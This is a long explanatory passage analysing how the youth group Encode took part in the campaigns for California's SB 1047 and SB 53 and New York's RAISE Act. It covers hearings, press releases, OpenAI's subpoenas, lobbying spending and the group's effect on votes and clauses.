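The best evidence of Encode's view of the amended RAISE Act is the list of "recent wins" on its website. The list describes the act as the nation's second landmark AI law and praises its transparency rules and 72-hour deadline. It links to the governor's announcement and does not mention the ban on unsafe releases that was dropped from the bill. Encode had evidently accepted the amended law as a success by 2026, though it may have fought for a stronger one before the signing.

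Encode has since backed stricter rules in Illinois. It says that it helped pass SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier AI companies' safety practices, and that it appeared beside Governor JB Pritzker at the signing. In New York, supporters of tougher rules have turned to a second bill. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that the bill would require independent audits and might limit the computing power that AI companies can use.

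## How did legislators use the young advocates' presence?

Legislators regularly had Encode's representatives testify but seldom mentioned that they were young. Wiener introduced them as sponsors, and two senators took up points from Revanur's first statement without naming her. In press releases, the bills' authors in both states relied on scientists, company founders and other governments' rules. When legislators spoke about young people, they usually meant children who needed protection.

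### Places at the witness table

Encode had a main witness at all four policy committee hearings on SB 1047 in 2024, two of which were held in each house. Gandhi testified on April 23, as CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) records, and again on July 2. The other two sponsors, counting the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund as one, split the remaining main witness places equally.

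Each hearing had only two places for witnesses. Encode took one every time and either a technical or an economic ally took the other, which looks deliberate. Who arranged this is less clear. Sponsors normally pick the witnesses, so the three groups may have agreed on the division among themselves. Wiener at least accepted it and presented the witnesses as his own.

His introductions were brief. On April 2, according to CalMatters, he called Revanur the president of Encode Justice and "also one of our sponsors". In June he added that she had founded the group. On April 23 he introduced Gandhi by job title. He did not mention anyone's age or describe Encode as a youth movement, leaving that to the witnesses.

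Wiener gave more detail about the credentials of people from outside the sponsoring groups. He told the committee on April 2 that large AI companies relied heavily on METR, the testing organisation where Chris Painter worked, and in June he named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies it had worked with. He described the scientists who endorsed the bill as two of the most cited machine learning researchers on the planet. On April 23 he also cited written support from Imbue, a startup that the bill would cover.

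Wiener said little about the young advocates partly out of habit. He introduced the other sponsors' witnesses just as plainly, and in June he left it to Ari Kagan to tell the committee about Kagan's own AI startup. In 2025, he presented Steve Newman, who did not work for a sponsor, as the co-founder of eight startups, but two months later he introduced Adam Billen only as being "from Encode, one of our sponsors". Wiener was therefore not singling out the young advocates. Still, he chose to tell committees about his supporters' scientific and business experience, and he did not present youth as a similar qualification.

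Wiener also turned to others when opponents raised a difficult point. On April 2, Jess Meyers of Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favoured established companies, and he offered to have Nathan Calvin answer her. Umberg declined the offer. In June, Wiener called on Painter to explain the cost of testing. Revanur was sitting with the supporters both times, but she had come to make a general appeal and the questions were about the bill's mechanics.

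Some of the members who would vote did not hear that appeal. The April 23 hearing began without a quorum, the minimum number of members a committee needs to vote. Its chair, Senator Bill Dodd, left during Wiener's opening speech to present a bill elsewhere, and the vice chair ran the hearing while Gandhi testified. In June, according to CalMatters, the committee reached a quorum only after Revanur had finished speaking. Such absences are common in Sacramento, and members can read letters and staff analyses. But a two-minute speech about a generation's future mainly affects the people in the room, so an absence hurt Encode more than it hurt a group whose case was in the analysis.

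### What committee members took up

Senator Roger Niello, a Republican who did not vote for the bill, made the clearest use of Revanur's testimony. He told the committee on April 2 that AI differed from other subjects on which California had acted before Congress. Most state rules can work within the state, he said, but a dangerous model built elsewhere could still harm Californians. He thought California would struggle to prevent such harm unless the other 49 states and foreign governments also acted.

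He then recalled "an important thing" one of Wiener's witnesses had said, that all eyes were on California. If that was true, he said, the state might pass something that would guide others, so he would not vote no. But he still had too many questions about the text to vote yes.

Niello had objected that a California law might not stop a model built in another country. Revanur's line gave him an answer, that the law could be a template for governments that had not yet acted. He did not name Revanur or mention her age, and the idea did not depend on either. Umberg had made much the same point before she spoke, saying that California's rules would become the standard for the United States and perhaps beyond. Niello still credited the witness, so her wording had at least stayed with him.

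Senator María Elena Durazo used the testimony to ask Wiener for more on equity. She said she was impressed by his first witness, who had been very articulate on the subject. She did not name the witness, but Revanur had spoken first and called for "safe, equitable AI" that would benefit everyone, while Calvin had not discussed equity. Durazo pointed out that millions of Californians still lacked an internet connection. She feared that AI would widen the same gaps in education, health care and information unless the state deliberately included everyone.

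Durazo had connected one of Revanur's words to a problem Revanur had not raised. Wiener answered by listing fairness measures, including whistleblower protections, CalCompute and a separate bill on algorithmic discrimination. He described CalCompute as a way for people outside the largest technology companies to build large models, and did not mention the young innovators Revanur had wanted it to help.

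None of the other senators who spoke about the bill that day referred to her. Dave Min drew on his background in banking to ask whether a state could regulate something so complex. Aisha Wahab, who had worked in technology, spoke from her own experience when she listed social media among the areas where the law had fallen behind. Umberg asked about legal definitions and starting dates. Min and Niello each brought up a film about a dangerous machine, *Terminator 2* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

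On April 23, Gandhi made the most ambitious claim to speak for a generation, saying he represented "millions of young people", though he also put Encode's membership at 1,000. He said governments had let young people down on climate change, gun violence and mental health, and that he refused to let the same happen with AI. No senator asked how a group of that size could represent millions, and none responded to his comparison between AI and those issues.

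After Gandhi spoke, the vice chair, Republican Scott Wilk, said he had changed his mind. He had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because the subject was over his head. He said he had since been reading a great deal about AI, that the federal government was not acting, and that he would rather err on the side of safety. Gandhi had also complained about Congress, but so had Wiener a few minutes earlier, and Wilk attributed his new view to his own reading. Two other members spoke. Bob Archuleta asked whether developers took security seriously, and Dodd praised Wiener's amendments.

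The June committee did not mention Revanur either. Its members questioned Wiener and the opponents about European law, the harm of waiting, the cost of testing and the state's ability to hire experts. In September 2025, according to CalMatters, Billen's account of the students' visit also drew no response, though members may have mentioned the students in private.

One reason for the silence is that young people had no special knowledge of the AI catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent, since nobody had lived through one. The June committee treated people with direct experience differently when it took up its next bill, which would make technology companies cut off an abuser's access to shared accounts and devices. Survivors had knowledge the committee needed to draft that bill. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, said the committee had telephoned survivors' organisations to make sure it understood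 their needs. A lobbyist for car manufacturers, who had concerns about the bill, left the question of deadlines to the victims' groups.

Revanur and Gandhi could therefore make the moral claim that those who would live longest with the results deserved a say, but they could not offer evidence about the risk. Legislators in these hearings neither disputed the claim nor built on it.

### Whom the authors quoted in press releases

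Wiener, Gounardes and Bores had more control over their press releases than over a hearing, because they could choose whom to quote and how to describe those people, with the governor and reporters in mind.

| Release | Outside people quoted | How Encode appears |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 passes the Assembly, August 2024 | Five: one scientist and four people from the sponsors or an affiliate | Gandhi quoted under his job title; group listed as a sponsor |
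| SB 53 awaits Newsom's decision, September 2025 | Eight: three academics, three technology founders or executives, and two people from other organisations | Listed as a sponsor in the last line |
| European rules and the RAISE Act, August 2025 | None | Not mentioned |
| California's example and the RAISE Act, September 2025 | None | Not mentioned |
| RAISE Act signed, December 2025 | None | Not mentioned |

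The 2024 release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener featured Geoffrey Hinton most prominently. He recalled training an early version of today's algorithms forty years before. Gandhi, who came after Calvin and Hendrycks, called the bill a critical step towards "responsible development and proactive governance" and said the vote showed that legislators understood the stakes. Neither his words nor his title connected Encode with young people.

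Wiener's staff should not take all the blame for this. Sponsors commonly supply their own quotations, and Gandhi may have preferred to sound like any other policy advocate on the day of a vote. A month later, he did speak for young people in the sponsors' own release about the veto. In the Assembly release, Wiener thanked a coalition from industry, academia and civil society. Encode was part of civil society, but Wiener did not list young people as a separate group.

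A year later, Wiener's staff published *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* to persuade a governor who had worried about innovation. They identified Newman by his startups and a popular video game he had helped create in the 1990s. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. The chief executives of two AI companies, Elicit and Scorecard, said more openness would help people make decisions about AI and deploy it safely. The staff left out all three sponsors, including Encode, probably because readers would expect sponsors to praise their own bill.

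The one children's advocate quoted in the release, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a group best known for advising parents on films and apps, spoke about competition rather than children. He said that Americans had to be able to trust AI if the country was to win the AI race. The staff quoted no union, although unions supported both of Wiener's bills. Youth groups were thus one of several constituencies missing from the release, which was aimed at a governor who mainly needed reassurance from experts and business.

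Gounardes and Bores used no outside voices in their three releases. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), they noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow a European code of practice. They argued that companies could not sign the code and then claim that New York's safeguards were impossible. To warn of the danger, they cited experts, international bodies and the "godfathers of AI". That nickname refers to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, though LeCun does not share the other two's alarm.

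After Newsom signed SB 53, the two legislators urged Hochul to follow him. In *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible. Now, New York Must Act* (2025), they wrote that the two states could together create a national standard in practice. Encode would have been a natural example of the link between the two measures, since it had sponsored the California law and supported the New York bill, but the legislators did not name it or any other group that had worked on either one.

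The New York State Senate published Gounardes and Bores's release on the signing of the RAISE Act a week after the parents' letter and five days after the students' newspaper article. The two legislators mentioned neither. They cited the International AI Safety Report, whose expert advisers came from 30 countries, and described the signing as a victory over lobbyists who had spent millions. Bores said that the public should control the future, "not a handful of AI giants". Revanur had made nearly the same complaint in Sacramento, but on behalf of her generation rather than everyone. There is no sign that Bores borrowed it from her, and many critics of the industry say something similar.

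### Children as the people to protect

Legislators spoke much more readily about young people as possible victims. Later in the June 2024 hearing, the committee heard a bill requiring parents who earn money from videos of their children to set some of it aside for them. Nancy Ooi, an undergraduate who had researched the subject, was among the witnesses. Assemblymember Liz Ortega asked to become a co-author of the bill, and Bauer-Kahan said the Legislature needed to do more to protect California's children. Both spoke warmly about the children in the videos, but neither commented on Ooi's testimony or age.

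Wiener took the same approach with SB 53. CalMatters records that in July 2025 he condemned the failed federal moratorium on state AI laws because it would have stopped states from protecting children from sexual deepfakes. He said the proposal was "fortunately killed" but did not credit Encode, which had campaigned against it, or any other group.

The reasons Newsom and Hochul gave for vetoing or signing the bills had little to do with youth advocates. The closest either governor's office came was a promise by Hochul's spokesperson to protect "children, families, and consumers".

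At the hearing on September 11, 2025, Diane Dixon asked Wiener for the worst that SB 53 was meant to prevent. He named weapons of mass destruction and attacks on banks or the electric grid, then added that AI models had tried to get children to kill themselves. This was the closest he came to what Revanur had told senators about suicide among her peers. Unlike Revanur, he said that such a death "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions. A single death would be far below the bill's threshold. Dixon called these great examples, then asked whether people with bad intentions would obey the law at all.

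## How did opponents describe the young advocates, and what were the replies?

Opponents of the three bills said little in public about the young people who campaigned for them. Someone gave them a sneering nickname, and in 2025 OpenAI suspected that Encode was secretly working with Elon Musk. The trade associations that opposed the bills argued about their contents and did not discuss the young advocates.

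### Insults about age

In a September 2025 Los Angeles Times column, Anita Chabria reported that people had "derogatorily" called Encode's members "backpack kids". She did not say who used the nickname or where, so it could have come from a lobbyist, a legislator's aide or a stranger online. The phrase does not seem to have appeared in print before. Chabria wanted SB 53 to pass, and the insult made Encode more sympathetic, so her column is weak evidence of how opponents in general saw the group.

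Encode's lobbyist, Lea-Ann Tratten, told Chabria that legislators had at first met Revanur's group with a "who are you, you're nothing" attitude, but that it now had "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies. Tratten had a reason to emphasize her client's progress, but little to gain by inventing a slight from legislators whose votes Encode needed.

The comparison with Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, is easier to trace, and it began as praise. In spring 2023, *Meet the Greta Thunberg of AI*, an edition of Politico's DFD newsletter, called Revanur "the closest thing" the movement to rein in AI had to its own Thunberg and noted that both had started at 15. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists then put the comparison in a headline, *Interview with Sneha Revanur, "the Greta Thunberg of AI"* (2024), in an issue about people trying to avert global disaster. Encode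 reposted both articles on its website, so it evidently took the comparison as a compliment.

In 2025, Chabria wrote that the label was an insult or a compliment depending on one's politics. That is plausible, since Thunberg has many detractors, but Chabria quoted nobody who had used it as an insult.

The comparison to Thunberg also fitted Encode better in 2023 than later. Revanur told DFD that Encode expected to expand "direct action" because it had "youth on the ground". The newsletter contrasted her politely worded letter to Washington with the young climate activists who had confronted Senator Dianne Feinstein in her office in 2019. In its campaigns for the frontier AI bills, Encode mostly used testimony, lobbying and press work, which resemble Thunberg's protests outside the Swedish parliament much less than direct action does.

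Revanur had made age an issue herself. In the same interview she complained of "a generation of policymakers who are out of touch". She said congressional offices usually sent her a staffer who handled judiciary or commerce matters and knew little about technology, and that state legislatures tended to be worse. In a letter that ten youth organisations signed, she asked for more young people on AI advisory boards and better technical literacy in government. Her complaint was as sweeping about older people as "backpack kids" was about younger ones, but it included a checkable claim about which offices employed staff with technical knowledge.

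She replied to her critics in 2025 that her generation would live with whatever AI brought. "People expect us to sort of hide in the corner," she told the Los Angeles Times, and she said Encode would carry on. She described the group as a "balanced, objective, thoughtful third party" that could act as a watchdog. "Objective" is hard to accept, since Encode was sponsoring the bill that legislators were about to vote on. But a watchdog can take sides on a bill and still be independent of the companies the bill would regulate, and OpenAI had just questioned Encode's independence.

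### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk helped found OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. In 2024, while running a competitor, xAI, he sued OpenAI, arguing that it had illegally turned itself from a charity into a business. Encode also opposed OpenAI's restructuring and filed an amicus brief, a statement to the court from someone who is not a party to the case, supporting some of Musk's arguments.

In early August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, seeking documents from Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025), *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's copy to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

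The subpoenas became public before the Legislature finished voting on SB 53, when Chabria reported in the week of the final votes that OpenAI wanted all of Encode's emails and other communications about the bill. The exact wording came out on October 10, after Newsom signed the bill. Calvin described the episode in a long thread on X, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered by posting the list of requests. The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of the company, transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*.

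| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Confined to Musk and his suspected allies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Records of coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute over OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Messages exchanged with the same people and organisations on those subjects | Yes |
| 4 | Records of gifts, loans or grants from Musk, including any merely discussed | Yes |
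| 5 | The name of every funder, with dates and amounts | No |
| 6 | Everything about OpenAI's governance or changes to it | No |
| 7 | Everything about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Records of any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Everything about Musk's takeover bid of February 2025 or any other bid | No |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, also received a subpoena. OpenAI named Meta and Zuckerberg because Musk had reportedly tried to bring Zuckerberg into his takeover bid.

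The seventh request matters most for SB 53. It mentioned Musk, but only as one example. Calvin said it would have covered his private texts and emails with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI could have obtained messages from students whom Encode took to Sacramento that month, who wanted the state to regulate the company. It would also have learned which legislators Encode was talking to while OpenAI was asking the governor's office to change the same bill.

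### What OpenAI said it wanted

Kwon said OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, a rival who wanted to damage it for financial gain. He wrote that Encode was among the first outsiders to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought it odd for an AI safety group to side with Musk and wanted to know whether OpenAI's competitors were behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step in a lawsuit and said they accuse nobody of wrongdoing.

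He also defended the word "all", saying that lawyers normally ask for everything on a subject and then negotiate a narrower request or face an objection. He added that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual delivery service, that deputies often do such work part-time, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange the delivery. Calvin described the visit as a surprise, and the two accounts have not been reconciled.

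Parts of this are reasonable. Lawyers often draft broad requests and expect to narrow them, and Encode had chosen to involve itself in the case. Even thezvi thought the request about Musk's donations was fairly well judged. Calvin accepted that OpenAI could have asked Encode about its funders and Musk in good faith.

Kwon's claim that the subpoena had nothing to do with SB 53 was less convincing. In the same post, he wrote that OpenAI had long been asking who paid for Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53". A bill about safety disclosures had no obvious connection to whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. OpenAI's requests to another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly covered SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate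 OpenAI*, counted at least seven nonprofits that had received subpoenas.

Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only offered comments to bring the bill into line with other standards. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), one of those comments, made while legislators were still negotiating the bill, urged Newsom's office to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Kwon noted in his defence that OpenAI had signed the European code and was still testing its models with the federal government, so OpenAI would probably have qualified for the exemption it proposed. A company can request such an exemption without formally opposing a bill, but this one would have removed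 much of what Encode wanted from the law.

### Encode's reply and its supporters

Calvin replied for Encode that Musk did not fund the group, had no part in SB 53 and had never spoken to its staff. Revanur called the suspicion "ridiculous and baseless" and said the amicus brief was Encode's only connection with Musk. Encode's lawyers sent a formal objection and handed over no documents. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, but Kwon said lawyers for the two sides had exchanged civil messages and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

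Calvin went further and accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He told Goldman that he had waited to speak out until Newsom signed SB 53 because he did not want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. He decided to do so when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, claimed in a LinkedIn post that the company had "worked to improve" the bill.

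Outsiders cannot prove OpenAI's motive, but some of its critics were well placed to judge its conduct. Joshua Achiam, who led mission alignment at OpenAI, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great", and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of its safety work but condemned what she called dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work. Neither said that Encode's account was correct in every detail.

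A judge in the Musk case had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to buy the company. Field reported that the judge said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. The judge was commenting on OpenAI's requests in general, not ruling on Encode's subpoena.

The experience of other subpoena recipients makes it less likely that OpenAI was only looking for Musk's money. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said her organisation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, but still received a broad subpoena. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, said OpenAI had demanded everything he had on its restructuring, although he had taken no part in the lawsuit. Kwon replied that the Midas Project had suddenly appeared and backed Musk's position. Johnston said the group was 19 months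 old and had never taken money from Musk, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

Broad requests are also expensive to answer. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such tactics might suit a fight between two huge companies but were "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits. Encode had only three full-time employees at the time, not counting Revanur, who was still at university. It found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover his group, in at least one case because of the dispute.

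### Who pays for Encode

Revanur told the newsletter DFD in 2023 that Encode's main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. DFD described him as left-leaning. He has no known link to Musk's lawsuit, and a group with an established funder had less need of a secret one. But she said this two years before the subpoena and before Encode started work on any of the frontier AI bills, so her answer does not establish who paid for those campaigns.

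Kwon therefore had better support for his claim that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding than for his hints about who might be behind it. Encode had no general duty to disclose it fully. American nonprofits must make their annual tax returns public, but the public versions usually leave out donors' names, so Encode's returns could show how much money it received without showing where it came from. Private foundations must list the grants they make, so a grant from Musk's foundation would appear in its return, but a personal gift from him, or one through an intermediary, might not.

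The wider suspicion about AI safety groups is that they serve donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. No named opponent seems to have made this charge against Encode, and OpenAI's nine requests do not mention it, though the demand for every funder's name would have covered such donors. Taking their money would not by itself make Encode a front, because a front group hides its backer and follows the backer's orders. Many charities openly take grants from foundations that share their views.

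SB 53 also weakens the charge of working for Musk, because it would bind his company xAI as well as OpenAI once xAI trained a large enough model. Encode had its own reason to support Musk's side in court, as thezvi pointed out, because people worried about AI safety did not want OpenAI's nonprofit to lose control of the company. Several organisations with no known ties to Musk also opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

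Other opponents made vaguer claims about who was behind AI regulation. The Decoder's report on the subpoenas quoted a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, as saying that a "vast force out there" wanted to slow down AI and create a patchwork of laws. The committee named no organisation or donor in the quoted passage, so the claim is hard to test. The word "vast" doesn't fit Encode, which had three full-time employees. The super PAC that advertised against Bores in New York probably chose an easier target than a student, since voters could punish an elected politician for the bill.

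### How the dispute ended

Musk's lawsuit went to trial with the question about Encode still unresolved. Kwon had said in October 2025 that the period for gathering evidence was over "and that's that". OpenAI completed its restructuring the same month. On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). An antitrust question remained open.

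Musk announced an appeal the next day and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explained that the jurors had answered only questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, the issue that had drawn Encode into the case. The verdict also does not show who funds Encode. OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk funded or directed the group, so Encode's denial has not been refuted, but nobody independent has publicly examined its accounts.

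### The trade associations' silence

The trade associations did not attack the young advocates. The closest any of them came was a letter of March 11, 2024 to Umberg's Senate Judiciary Committee, which Todd O'Boyle wrote for Chamber of Progress (2024). He said that the "authors and sponsors" of SB 1047 were clearly concerned about harmful uses of AI, but that the bill "misdirects this anxiety". "Anxiety" is a slightly condescending word, but he applied it equally to Wiener and all three sponsors. The letter mentions young people only as students who might one day use AI to talk with historical figures.

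NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, raised five objections to the New York bill in its press release *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, which did not criticize the bill's supporters. Tech:NYC thanked Hochul when she signed the act and did not mention the campaign. CalChamber's witnesses had also spoken only about liability and drafting at the California hearings.

Their strongest case rests on objections that industry witnesses had also raised in Sacramento: developers cannot foresee every misuse, so the law should punish the misuser, and any rules for developers should be national. O'Boyle's letter showed that the early text of SB 1047 made misuse even harder to foresee, because a dangerous ability counted against a model even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. A company facing large penalties under such a standard will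 sensibly hold back, and the public will never see the medicines or small businesses lost as a result.

This argument is serious, and legislators in both states accepted parts of it in later versions of their bills. Its weakest step is the one about punishing the user. A further penalty for misusing software is unlikely to deter someone planning mass murder, and the developer is often the only party able to test a model before anyone else can use it.

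NetChoice objected under the First Amendment that the RAISE Act would force companies to speak. This objection became more relevant as the bills became milder, because once legislators had dropped the ban on unsafe releases, most of what remained in both states was a duty to publish and report. Companies that had objected to the early bills as too prescriptive could still object to the later ones on this ground.

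None of these arguments addressed Revanur's claim that her generation deserved a say. A trade association had little reason to address it, because disputing it would have meant arguing with a teenager about her own future, and agreeing with it would not have changed the association's objections to the text. O'Boyle's letter did praise CalCompute, as Revanur did before the same committee three weeks later.

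## Did the youth groups change the bills or the votes?

Encode's lobbyist, Lea-Ann Tratten, made the strongest public claim for the group's influence when she said that legislators who once dismissed it now gave it "an equal seat at the table" with the technology companies. Anita Chabria quoted her in the Los Angeles Times in the week of the final votes on SB 53. Chabria attributed the change to sheer persistence and wrote that Encode had lobbied so effectively that the bill had a chance of passing.

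Encode paid Tratten, and Chabria was arguing for the bill. Chabria also qualified the claim, noting that other groups were working on SB 53 and that the industry had weakened it. The main doubt was whether Newsom would sign the bill, not whether the Legislature would pass it. Legislators had passed a much stronger bill by the same author a year earlier, and no senator had voted against SB 53 in the spring.

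People without a stake in Encode's reputation have said much less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the September hearing, names Encode as a sponsor but describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of Newsom's expert group. The only supporter's letter it quotes is from Anthropic, which commended Wiener and Newsom. OpenAI's subpoena of Encode suggests that the company took the group seriously, but OpenAI also subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits.

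No legislator appears to have said publicly that Encode changed a vote or a clause of SB 53. The closest example is from 2024, when Senator Niello cited a line of Revanur's as a reason not to vote against SB 1047. He abstained, which did not help the bill, because a California bill needs a majority of all members, not just of those voting.

### The votes and the governors' decisions

SB 1047 and SB 53 would probably have passed without Encode. SB 1047 won at least 48 votes in the Assembly, where it needed 41, and 30 on its final text in the Senate, where it needed 21. Encode would have decided the result only if it had won at least eight Assembly votes that nobody else could have. SB 53 had a wider margin in the Assembly, with 59 votes. Democrats hold a supermajority in both houses, and both bills had a Democratic author and union support.

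Floor votes can fail to reflect a sponsor's influence, though. Lobbyists do much of their persuading before a bill reaches the floor, and members who can see that a bill will pass may join the majority for other reasons. A group could also help keep a bill alive in committee, which the final count would not show.

The governors' decisions are a better test because they differed. Encode sponsored both California bills, so its sponsorship cannot explain why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other. Sponsorship might still have been necessary for both, but New York's RAISE Act is evidence against that. Hochul signed it even though it had no outside sponsor, although Encode did support it.

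| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Encode's role | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| Unions | Supported it | Supported it |
| Ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Report from the governor's experts | None yet | Published before the safety rules went in |
| Governor's office | Objected after the bill had passed | Helped shape the final text, by Encode's account |
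| Anthropic | Mixed feelings | Endorsed it |
| Newsom's decision | Veto | Signature |

The changes to the text and to the governor's part in writing it probably mattered most. Committee staff called SB 53 "very light-touch". Encode's account to Johnson of the governor's role is somewhat credible because it gives Newsom's staff credit that the group might have claimed for itself. Anthropic endorsed the bill only after those amendments appeared. Its support may have reassured legislators and made signing easier, but the governor's office had already been working on the text by then.

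Congress had passed no frontier AI law in either 2024 or 2025, yet Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so federal inaction explains less than it seems to. The proposed ten-year block on state AI laws was new in 2025.

Encode's best claim to have affected the outcome is outside Sacramento, where it helped organise the opposition to the moratorium, though many others fought it too. Encode publicised a letter against the moratorium from 260 state legislators from every state, led by a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota. Legislators defending their own powers did not need a youth group to tell them why the plan was bad for them, but Encode may have helped keep the opposition together.

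### What each side spent

Encode had far less money than its opponents, but the exact gap is hard to determine because there seems to be no published total for what Encode, Economic Security California Action or the Secure AI Project spent on lobbying in Sacramento. Their state filings would be the place to look.

Reporters have paid more attention to the companies. Google spent $10 million in 2024 fighting AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism, and more than $3.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Technology companies spent at least $2.5 million lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, according to Wu's *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills*. During that year's fight over companion chatbots, Tech Policy Press reported that Chamber of Progress and TechNet, two trade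 associations that opposed Wiener's bills, had each disclosed nearly $200,000 in lobbying. In New York, Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

The only available figure for Encode is federal. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists a total of $90,000 across three filings. The site compiles other people's disclosures, so it is a weaker source than the filings themselves.

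| Who | Where | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | California | $10 million, including the fight over journalism funding | 2024 |
| Google | California | More than $3.5 million | 2025 |
| Technology companies together | California | At least $2.5 million | January to June 2025 |
| Chamber of Progress and TechNet | California | Nearly $200,000 each | Part of 2025 |
| American Innovators Network | New York | Over $250,000 in lobbying contracts | 2025 |
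| Encode | Congress, not the states | $90,000 | Three filings |

These amounts cover different subjects and periods, so adding them up would be meaningless. Nobody has separated what any company spent on SB 1047 or SB 53 alone. Google's spending fell by almost two thirds in the year SB 53 passed, which is consistent with the industry fearing that bill less, but the 2024 total also included spending on the journalism bill. The Legislature passed SB 1047 in the year Google spent the most, so money did not decide the vote. It is unknown whether money influenced the veto.

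Encode's website names several of its funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations OpenAI had asked about in its subpoena. Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. The website gives no amounts, so the list does not show how much Encode could spend on a bill.

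### Clauses with a known origin

A clause that Encode requested before it appeared in a bill would be much better evidence of influence than a vote count. However, the documented source of SB 53's main provisions is the recommendations of Newsom's experts. They recommended a way to update the thresholds that decide who must comply, and the bill required the Department of Technology to propose new definitions every year. They also recommended mandatory incident reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, and the bill let the public submit reports to the state's system.

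When Wiener added the safety rules in July 2025, he and Encode both attributed them to the expert group. Their press releases also made the argument from voluntary commitments in nearly the same words, with Encode writing of levelling the playing field and Wiener's office of "a level playing field". The similar wording suggests that they agreed on a message or worked from a shared draft, but it does not show who wanted which rule first.

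The whistleblower rules are a better candidate for a change the youth groups brought about. In spring 2025, Encode and its partners called for an anonymous reporting channel inside each company, and the final law requires large developers to provide one and to send monthly updates to the person who reported. But the groups were supporting a bill that Wiener had already introduced, and SB 1047 had also protected whistleblowers. Three organisations sponsored the 2025 bill, so Encode could not take sole credit even if the request succeeded.

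Staff did attribute the September cuts to outside pressure, writing that the changes, which included removing the audits and lowering the fine, were meant "to address opposition concerns". The bill also allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate federal rules as a substitute for some of California's, but only if they are at least as strict. OpenAI had asked Newsom's office for a similar but looser provision, though nobody has said publicly that the idea came from OpenAI.

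The one clear case of a change made at Encode's request came in July 2026, on a bill it did not sponsor. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have set up a state commission to write standards for auditing AI systems. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI. Encode's position was "support if amended". It objected that the governor would appoint too many of the commissioners and asked for the Legislature to choose "a meaningful share" of them. As a model, it cited a section of state law created by SB 53, under which legislative leaders choose six of the 14 members of the CalCompute consortium.

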